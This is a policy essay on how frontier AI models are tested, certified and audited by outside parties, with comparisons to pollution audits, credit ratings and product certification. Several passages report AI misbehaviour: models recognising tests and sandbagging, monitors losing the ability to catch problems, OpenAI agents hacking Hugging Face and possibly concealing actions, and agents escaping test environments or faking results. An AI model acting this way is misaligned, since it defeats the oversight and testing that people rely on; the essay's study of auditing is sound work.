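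Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) offer a partial explanation in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*. In their survey of 172 ISO-certified firms in China, firms put the standard into practice more thoroughly when customers monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses. UL's mark likewise depended on insurers and buyers who cared about it.

The pollution studies are only partly encouraging for AI. Researchers could compare certificates with results because factories had to report their emissions or violations to the authorities. There is no similar public record of harm from AI models, so it might take years for anyone to notice if certified developers were no safer than others.

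### AI standards and the pace of releases

ISO and IEC set up SC 42, the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, in 2017, and ANSI runs its secretariat. The committee has also worked on a series of documents about testing AI systems. Much of its work deals with AI in general, including terminology, risk management and data quality, and a tester couldn't use that work to decide whether a particular frontier model is too dangerous to release.

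The European Union has tried to move faster and to attach legal consequences to its standards. Under its AI Act, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

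adamleonsmith, in *What happened*, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the organisations' limited resources and requirements that existing international standards did not cover. The committee was also unusually large and diverse, which made consensus slower. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

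The first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request. It covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, so here too, a standard for organisations came before the technical ones. The rest were still under development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard against the law before giving it legal effect. By then, the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready.

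Critics could also reasonably worry that working faster makes the process less open. A small group of experts can finish a draft sooner, but fewer people see how it settles disputes. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the issue with the Commission in November.

None of these European standards is specifically for frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards on general-purpose models, the AI Act's category for models such as OpenAI's GPTs. The Commission points developers to a code of practice, but following it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

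In the United States, NIST began a pilot of "zero drafts" in March 2025. NIST collects ideas from the public, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a private standards organisation, whose members then develop it by consensus. In July 2025, NIST published an outline for a draft on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Having a preliminary text probably saves a committee time at the beginning, but the draft must still go through the later ballots.

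Developers release models much more often. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos in April, and Mythos 5 by mid-June. A developer that releases a major model every two months will release about 18 during a 36-month ISO project and four or five during the shortest one. A committee that began by studying the best model available at the time would publish a standard for models that few people still used.

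This is a serious problem for a standard that names particular tasks and passing scores, but less so for one that covers how to run and report tests. A rule requiring testers to disclose how many attempts a model had, or which tools it could use, would be about as useful for next year's model as for this year's.

### Why frontier tests are hard to standardise

Most AI tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) lists several of their weaknesses. One is saturation, which happens when the leading models all get nearly everything right and the benchmark no longer separates a dangerous model from a slightly weaker one. ISO allows the first edition of a standard to remain unchanged for up to five years. A committee can revise it sooner, but any revision is a new project.

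Ho and colleagues also warn about leakage, where a model's training data includes the test. Printing the tasks in a published standard would make leakage very likely. The tester could keep the tasks secret, as NIST does with the data for its new evaluation platform, but then it is harder for outsiders to check whether the tasks are any good.

Many results also come without a margin of error. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results. The omission can be important. Suppose a model completes 30 of 50 hacking tasks, a success rate of 60%. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind of work that matters, the standard error is

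√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07

and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 46% to 74%. A rival that completes 35 tasks might be no better at all. A tester would need about 1,000 tasks to bring the margin down to three percentage points. Even this is optimistic, because real tasks often resemble one another and nobody knows how well they represent actual attacks.

A standard could fix this problem fairly easily by requiring testers to report uncertainty, as ISO/IEC 17025 already does for laboratories. Changes that developers make after the test would be harder to deal with. Ho and colleagues note that benchmarks don't capture these changes or the behaviour of real users.

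Some models also recognise tests, which may change how they behave. When auditing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs in the model's internal workings that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A tester can't correct the result without this information.

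Emissions testing has had a similar problem. Until 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen designed the deception, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. But in both cases, testers need evidence from ordinary use, because a more precise laboratory test wouldn't solve the problem.

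### Certifying processes and monitoring

Because of these difficulties, some researchers would rather check how a developer works and how its systems behave over time than certify a single test result. Ho and colleagues argue for continuing evaluation, with pilots, randomised trials and measurement of performance after deployment. They point out that US federal agencies already have instructions to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. A large buyer could write similar requirements into its contracts.

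The main attraction of certifying a developer's processes is that the requirements would not become obsolete when the next model came out. A certifier could check whether the developer tests every new version, investigates incidents and gives somebody the authority to stop a release. These checks would also reveal failures that a benchmark cannot, such as a developer ignoring a worrying test result.

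But there is little evidence that good AI processes produce safe AI. Kim and colleagues designed an assurance method that examines both processes and outcomes, applied it to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The method found problems specific to each system, which is a promising start, but neither system resembled a frontier model. The study also did not try to establish that better processes cause better outcomes, and the ceremonial audits Boiral describes are a reason to be cautious about assuming that they do.

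Monitoring has problems of its own. Developers commonly use one AI model to watch another, reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A certificate that a developer has monitors in place would provide less assurance if the monitors could no longer catch much. Monitoring also comes too late for some dangers. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can't watch what users do with it or take it back.

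Process certification therefore seems useful alongside model tests, but weak as a replacement for them. It would be more credible if the certifier repeated some of the developer's tests on the current version of the model, much as UL's inspectors take samples from the production line. ISO could help write the rules for these repeat tests and leave the choice of tasks to testers who can change them every few weeks. The certifier would need access to the model, which neither ISO nor a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 can provide.

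## How outside testers get access to frontier models

A private tester usually needs a developer's permission to see more of a frontier model than the public can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Developers gave a few evaluators earlier or deeper access, usually under confidential contracts. The kind of access limits what a tester can conclude, so two testers with different access could reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

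### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose a hospital group asks a tester whether a new model could help a criminal break into its network. With an ordinary subscription, the tester can ask the model for help and see what it does. If the model produces a working attack, criminals can probably get one too. A refusal is much harder to interpret, because the model might be unable to help or might help anyone who words the request more cleverly. The tester also has to wait until the model is on sale, and can't tell whether the developer changed the model's filters or hidden instructions during the test.

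An application programming interface (API) lets testers send a model thousands of requests from their own software. Developers can also give chosen testers access to unreleased versions or to the model's unedited reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. This reasoning can help testers tell whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because it recognised the test and held back, which researchers call sandbagging.

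METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had access to GPT-5's full written reasoning when it evaluated the OpenAI model in 2025. METR concluded that GPT-5 did not pose catastrophic risks of the three kinds it examined, and seeing the reasoning made METR more confident than usual, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. But written reasoning can leave things out, so finding nothing suspicious in it doesn't prove that the model performed as well as it could.

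Outside testers who examine a model before its release can influence the release, but the public may get a different version from the one they tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version. Customers could learn little about that later version from Apollo's verdict, which applied only to the early one.

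Suppose the developer also supplies a version without safeguards, as developers often have for the US government's centre. This version completes 40 of the tester's 50 hacking tasks, and the public version completes two. The hospital group then knows that the model has dangerous skills and that its safeguards stopped nearly all of these attempts. It still doesn't know how well the safeguards would work against someone who spent months trying to bypass them.

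Developers also have models that they never sell. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit covers a well-behaved flagship product but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that an internal research model accounted for about 95% of the AI agents involved. A tester could have examined every model OpenAI sold without encountering that model.

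The deepest technical access is to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, a tester can study the model's inner workings or retrain it to bring out abilities that don't appear under ordinary questioning. A tester with only the weights can't see how the finished product behaves, because its filters and monitoring are separate software. Stolen weights are also dangerous, because a thief could run the model without those protections.

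Training records can help explain where a behaviour came from. For example, they may show that the hacking tasks had leaked into the training data, or that the developer had accidentally rewarded cheating. The tester still has to run the model to find out how it will behave in a new situation.

Interviews and internal documents can show who approved a release and whether anyone objected. Employees may forget things or protect their employer, so a careful tester would compare their accounts with logs and minutes from the time.

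### The terms developers set

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is a good guide to what outside testing large developers were prepared to accept. According to the report, an outside tester can confirm the developer's own results, examine the same safety claims with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks.

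If a developer finds that its model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, an outside tester might repeat the tests behind that finding. The tester needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often difficult to get. The developer may consider some of the techniques too sensitive to share. And because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, even an exact repeat of the tests can produce a different score.

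The Forum says developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In practice, the developer decides what counts as meaningful. It could invite a tester while there is still time to change the model, or a few days before a planned launch. The Forum's report describes members' practices and does not commit them to anything.

Contracts add further restrictions. Brundage and colleagues found that the public rarely sees their terms and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Some developers don't name the testers in their system cards, the documents they publish about new models. METR evaluated GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report, which was not METR's usual practice. Readers can't check whether a legal review removed anything besides trade secrets.

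Most assessments also happen only once, and developers frequently update their systems without giving testers another look.

Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about giving outside testers sensitive material such as model weights. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits, according to METR (2026). In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

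As a compromise, testers can work at the developer's offices, so that sensitive material stays on the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could see the most sensitive information on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This seems sensible, although the developer then also controls the equipment and the testers' working hours.

Rival developers have the expertise and security to test each other's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that each company gave the other API access to models with fewer safeguards. Shortly after the joint tests ended, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to its models, alleging a breach of its terms of service. A company that tests a competitor's models runs some risk of losing access in a commercial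 dispute.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to make these differences visible. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Length | Main access | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, with its reasoning and with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Possible, with early pilots complete |
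| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to models' internals; all safeguards removable; samples of training and testing logs; some training data; records of decisions and past incidents; staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026, given enough investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the internals of all models; authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet possible |
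| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet possible |

At AAL-1, the hospital group's tester would run private hacking tests, try to get past the safeguards and ask staff who is responsible for safety. The tester would still have to take the company's word for much else, including how it trained the model. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

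An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's tests to see whether the developer had run them as described. The auditor would also use the model's internals to look for sandbagging, and compare statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model was the one customers were using. To check whether managers had followed the developer's rules, the auditor would review release checklists and records of past decisions.

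Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that tries to deceive the auditor. An AAL-3 audit would address that possibility, and an AAL-4 audit is meant to rule out any significant deception. AAL-4 would require an account of the company's computing hardware, partly because unexplained use could point to an undisclosed model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They based the levels largely on experience in other industries, and there is little evidence yet of how many more problems an AAL-2 audit of an AI company would find. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and AIUC, and would probably gain work if auditing spread. Still, the levels would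 make it harder for a company to present a two-week test of one model as an audit of the whole business.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what access a well-regarded tester could get in 2026. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the analysis with Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29 and published their report on August 26.

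The agreement listed seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

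OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, June 26 to July 13, although related activity had begun in May and continued after the cut-off.

The agreement excluded several things that an insurer or regulator would probably want to know. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They also did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, see its separate report before publication or check that report's claims.

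OpenAI initially planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices, but it invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That method could have missed agents that took part in other ways. For the third visit OpenAI ran a broader search, and the investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, along with 1.2 million entries from the main channel the agents had used to communicate. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

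To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check was not fully independent, but it was better than simply trusting the company's selection.

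The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had shut it down after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a serious limitation because the investigators couldn't change one part of the situation, such as the agents' instructions, and see whether the behaviour changed too. The transcripts were better evidence of what the agents did than of what caused it.

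There was also far too much material for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each had contained only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work, to read 1,300 of them.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 in API credits by their estimate. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI provided the credits free. The estimate values the usage at API prices, so it probably cost OpenAI less. METR took no payment for the inquiry, in line with its standard policy, but it still relied on the company it was investigating for an expensive resource.

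Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They checked what they could by hand but could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work. They could also state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description in the text, and they reported that it hadn't. One acknowledged removal concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model. The investigators also made corrections and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

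Readers disagreed about the report's value. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that the report shouldn't be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first access was inadequate. The criticism of the terms is fair, but the findings are still useful. The investigators published 91 pages, against 37 in OpenAI's own report, and described the weaknesses in their evidence at length. Their report is fairly strong evidence about what happened during one week, but much weaker evidence about whether it will happen again.

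METR wants broader powers for such inquiries. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst incidents, it wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse the training data.

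### The dismissals at OpenAI

The inquiry also depended on OpenAI employees who were willing to talk. On October 1, five weeks after the report came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that in an open letter on October 8, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information.

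OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not detail the alleged violations, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

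Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him because of the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

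The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, because outsiders have not seen the messages in question. A developer has to be able to discipline someone who leaks secrets. But the researchers also warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for its decision, employees who don't know which conversations are safe will probably tell testers less.

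A clearer agreement between developer and tester could help, for example by naming the employees who may speak to the tester, listing the subjects they may discuss and protecting anyone who follows the rules. Brundage and colleagues take a similar lesson from aviation, where people need protection from retaliation if they are to report safety problems. The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

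### Tests that need the government

None of the work at OpenAI required a security clearance. Private testers can also count completed hacking tasks, look for signs of deception and review a company's records without government help. They have difficulty when a test depends on classified information. For instance, a tester who asks a model about nuclear weapon design has to know the correct answers, and US law classifies many of them. The NSA may know of foreign hacking methods that no private tester has seen. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers may lack the data or expertise to test in classified areas.

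Only the government can grant security clearances, and classified work has to take place at approved sites on approved computers. A private tester could meet these requirements as a contractor, but a federal agency would have to sponsor it and could later end the arrangement.

The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors already meet most of these conditions. They include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department, and their agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision about each model, much as they do when outside assessors review cloud services for government use.

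The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. Time may be the harder constraint, since even a ten-day review would take a third of the 30 days the federal order on classified testing allows.

These centres would be independent of AI developers but not of the government. The Defense Department pays for much of their work, and the NSA is part of that department. A centre could find a technical error in the NSA's tests, which would be an improvement, but it would struggle to publish a result that the White House wanted to keep secret.

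Testing can also be semi-public, with a company building the test and the government deciding how to use the results. On October 28, 2026, Scale AI, which builds evaluations for companies and governments, released DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with the Commerce Department's centre. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. Scale keeps the data private to prevent leakage.

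Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might have a harmful use. Publishing these findings informs other developers and buyers without giving anyone instructions for causing harm. However, the partnership began in February 2025, so its first benchmark took 20 months to appear. Scale says it could repeat the process in other fields, and would need to work much faster to keep up with new models.

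Another way to limit secrecy is to publish results in tiers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outsiders could get a summary or a redacted report, while the developer's board, its executives and in some cases regulators get the full version. After a classified hacking test, the public version might name the model, give its release date, and state whether the model crossed the threshold and how confident the testers were. A hospital with its own security team might get more detail, and only cleared officials would see the attacks.

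The drawback is that most readers would have to trust whoever decided what went into each version. A developer or an official could move an embarrassing finding into the secret version. The statement about redactions in the METR report offers some protection, because a tester can use one to say publicly that something important is missing without revealing what it is. This only works if the developer or agency can't remove the statement too.

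### Making access hard to withdraw

METR and Redwood got more access from OpenAI by asking for it, but they had no power to require it. A law could give testers that power. One LessWrong commenter wanted AI investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Congress gave the board legal powers to inspect wreckage and demand records, so an airline cannot turn its investigators away because it disliked their last report. The European Commission already has legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, and the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to Stan.

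A law's wording would matter a great deal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment schemes could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Similarly, a testing right limited to models on public sale would not have covered the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face incident.

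Without a law, a tester could ask for a multiyear contract that guarantees a minimum testing period for every new model, access to internal models above a certain capability, and the right to publish after a short security review. The contract could also require long notice before either side ends it. Developers could agree to this immediately, and AAL-3 audits would need multiyear engagements anyway. But a developer could still refuse to renew the contract, or break it and pay damages, and a small nonprofit might not be able to afford the lawsuit.

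Buyers could make continued access for outside testers a condition of sale, just as UL makes factory inspections a condition of using its mark. A hospital group's contract might let the group stop paying if the developer denied access to an agreed tester. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strongest requirements for areas such as health and defence. But only a few companies sell frontier models, so a single hospital group would have little bargaining power. If most large hospitals, banks and insurers asked for the same clause, a developer would lose much more business by refusing access.

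## Who pays the tester and who chooses it

A tester with excellent access may still go easy on a developer it hopes to work for again. Frontier developers can largely choose the outside safety auditors that the White House has told them to hire. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September calls for independent assessments but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified to do the work. The gap is real, although Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would probably benefit from strict qualification rules.

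### When a softer report pays

Capture is the state in which a body meant to check an industry serves it instead. Money is one way to get there. A tester gains financially by softening a report when

d × V > p × L

where d is the added chance of losing the client after a harsh report, V is the client's future value to the tester, p is the chance that someone catches the softening, and L is what the tester then loses.

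Suppose a tester finds a serious weakness in a model's safeguards. The tester stands to earn $10 million from future work for the developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by 50 percentage points. The harsh report would cost the tester $5 million on average. If outsiders would catch a softened report one time in ten, getting caught must cost the tester more than $50 million to deter it from softening the report. A small tester with only $15 million can't lose that much, so outsiders would have to catch softened reports more than a third of the time to deter it.

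These figures are invented, and few testers would do the calculation. Brundage and colleagues warn that the bias may be unconscious. A tester might agree to a narrower scope or choose milder wording.

A tester with more clients has more to lose from softening. Suppose a tester has n clients of equal value and would lose all of them if caught. Then L = n × V, the client's value cancels out, and softening pays only when p is below d / n. With d at 0.5, a 0.5% chance of being caught is enough to deter a tester with 100 clients. With five clients, the chance must be 10%, and if one client supplies half of the tester's income, it must be 25%. UL had thousands of customers, while a tester of frontier models might have five.

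### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays and chooses the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

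Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

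- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, and nothing from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges did not compete for the same audits.
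- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, compared with 59% in the back-checks. They had put 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

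The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors. But auditors still put 39% of the particle readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

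The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. This is probably because the regulator reserved its severe penalties mostly for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 50% above it. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest report on a frontier model might have less effect, since nobody in the United States has a general duty to act on one.

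Random assignment and central payment reduced d in the inequality, because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome result. The back-checks raised p, and better pay gave auditors more to lose. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The study covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

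Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015 (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*) and also a predetermined fee (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*). India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random selection, and they bar auditors with financial or family ties to a project (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But the rules leave fees to later government guidelines and don't mention the conflict of interest that payment can create (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025).

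### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P followed in 1974. For the four years in between, they rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch. Afterward they rose, and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This fits the inequality, since a client that pays higher fees has a larger V.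 Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding by Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

However, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. It interprets the higher ratings as more informative. One possible reason is that companies give more information to agencies they pay. AI developers might likewise give better access to testers they hire, so a ban on direct payment could make testers more independent but less well informed.

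Charging investors can also create a conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond would usually prefer a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters lean towards the position of the investor who pays them, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural customers for AI audits because they need accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer that had already sold a developer a large policy might be less keen to publish bad news about that developer.

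### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) commissioned the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its breast implants under European rules, according to Taylor Wessing (2017). TÜV certified them. But PIP had used industrial-grade silicone, and more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

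The case doesn't prove that TÜV went easy on a paying client. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV maintained its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves. TÜV also called PIP's fraud undetectable. A certifier that had audited an AI developer's procedures under ISO/IEC 42001 could offer a similar defence after an accident, because it would never have tested the model.

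The court cases show how uncertain L can be. A French court found TÜV liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2015, so hundreds of women had to return their compensation. In October 2018 another French ruling favoured the victims. In a separate case, a court had already ordered TÜV to deposit €60 million towards possible compensation for 20,000 women, or €3,000 each, according to Medical Xpress (2018). In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal rejected many of the claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

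Courts also disagreed about what TÜV should have noticed. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* discusses a French ruling that a thorough enough inspection could have uncovered the fraud. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, and the last German case ended in 2023. That was 13 years after the implants left the market. If a tester expects to lose only one in three such lawsuits, a possible $50 million judgment deters it about as much as a certain loss of $17 million, and a long delay weakens the deterrent further.

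### Other ways to depend on a developer

A tester that takes no fees may still rely on a developer's computing credits, as METR did with OpenAI, and it needs access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may put testers under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise their access. V in the inequality therefore includes the research a tester could do with future models and the donations that research attracts. A central fund for fees would not remove this pressure.

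A tester has a further conflict of interest if it also sells other services to the developer. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then evaluates them. If the firm wrote a critical report, it would lose consulting work as well as audit fees, and it would be criticising controls it helped design.

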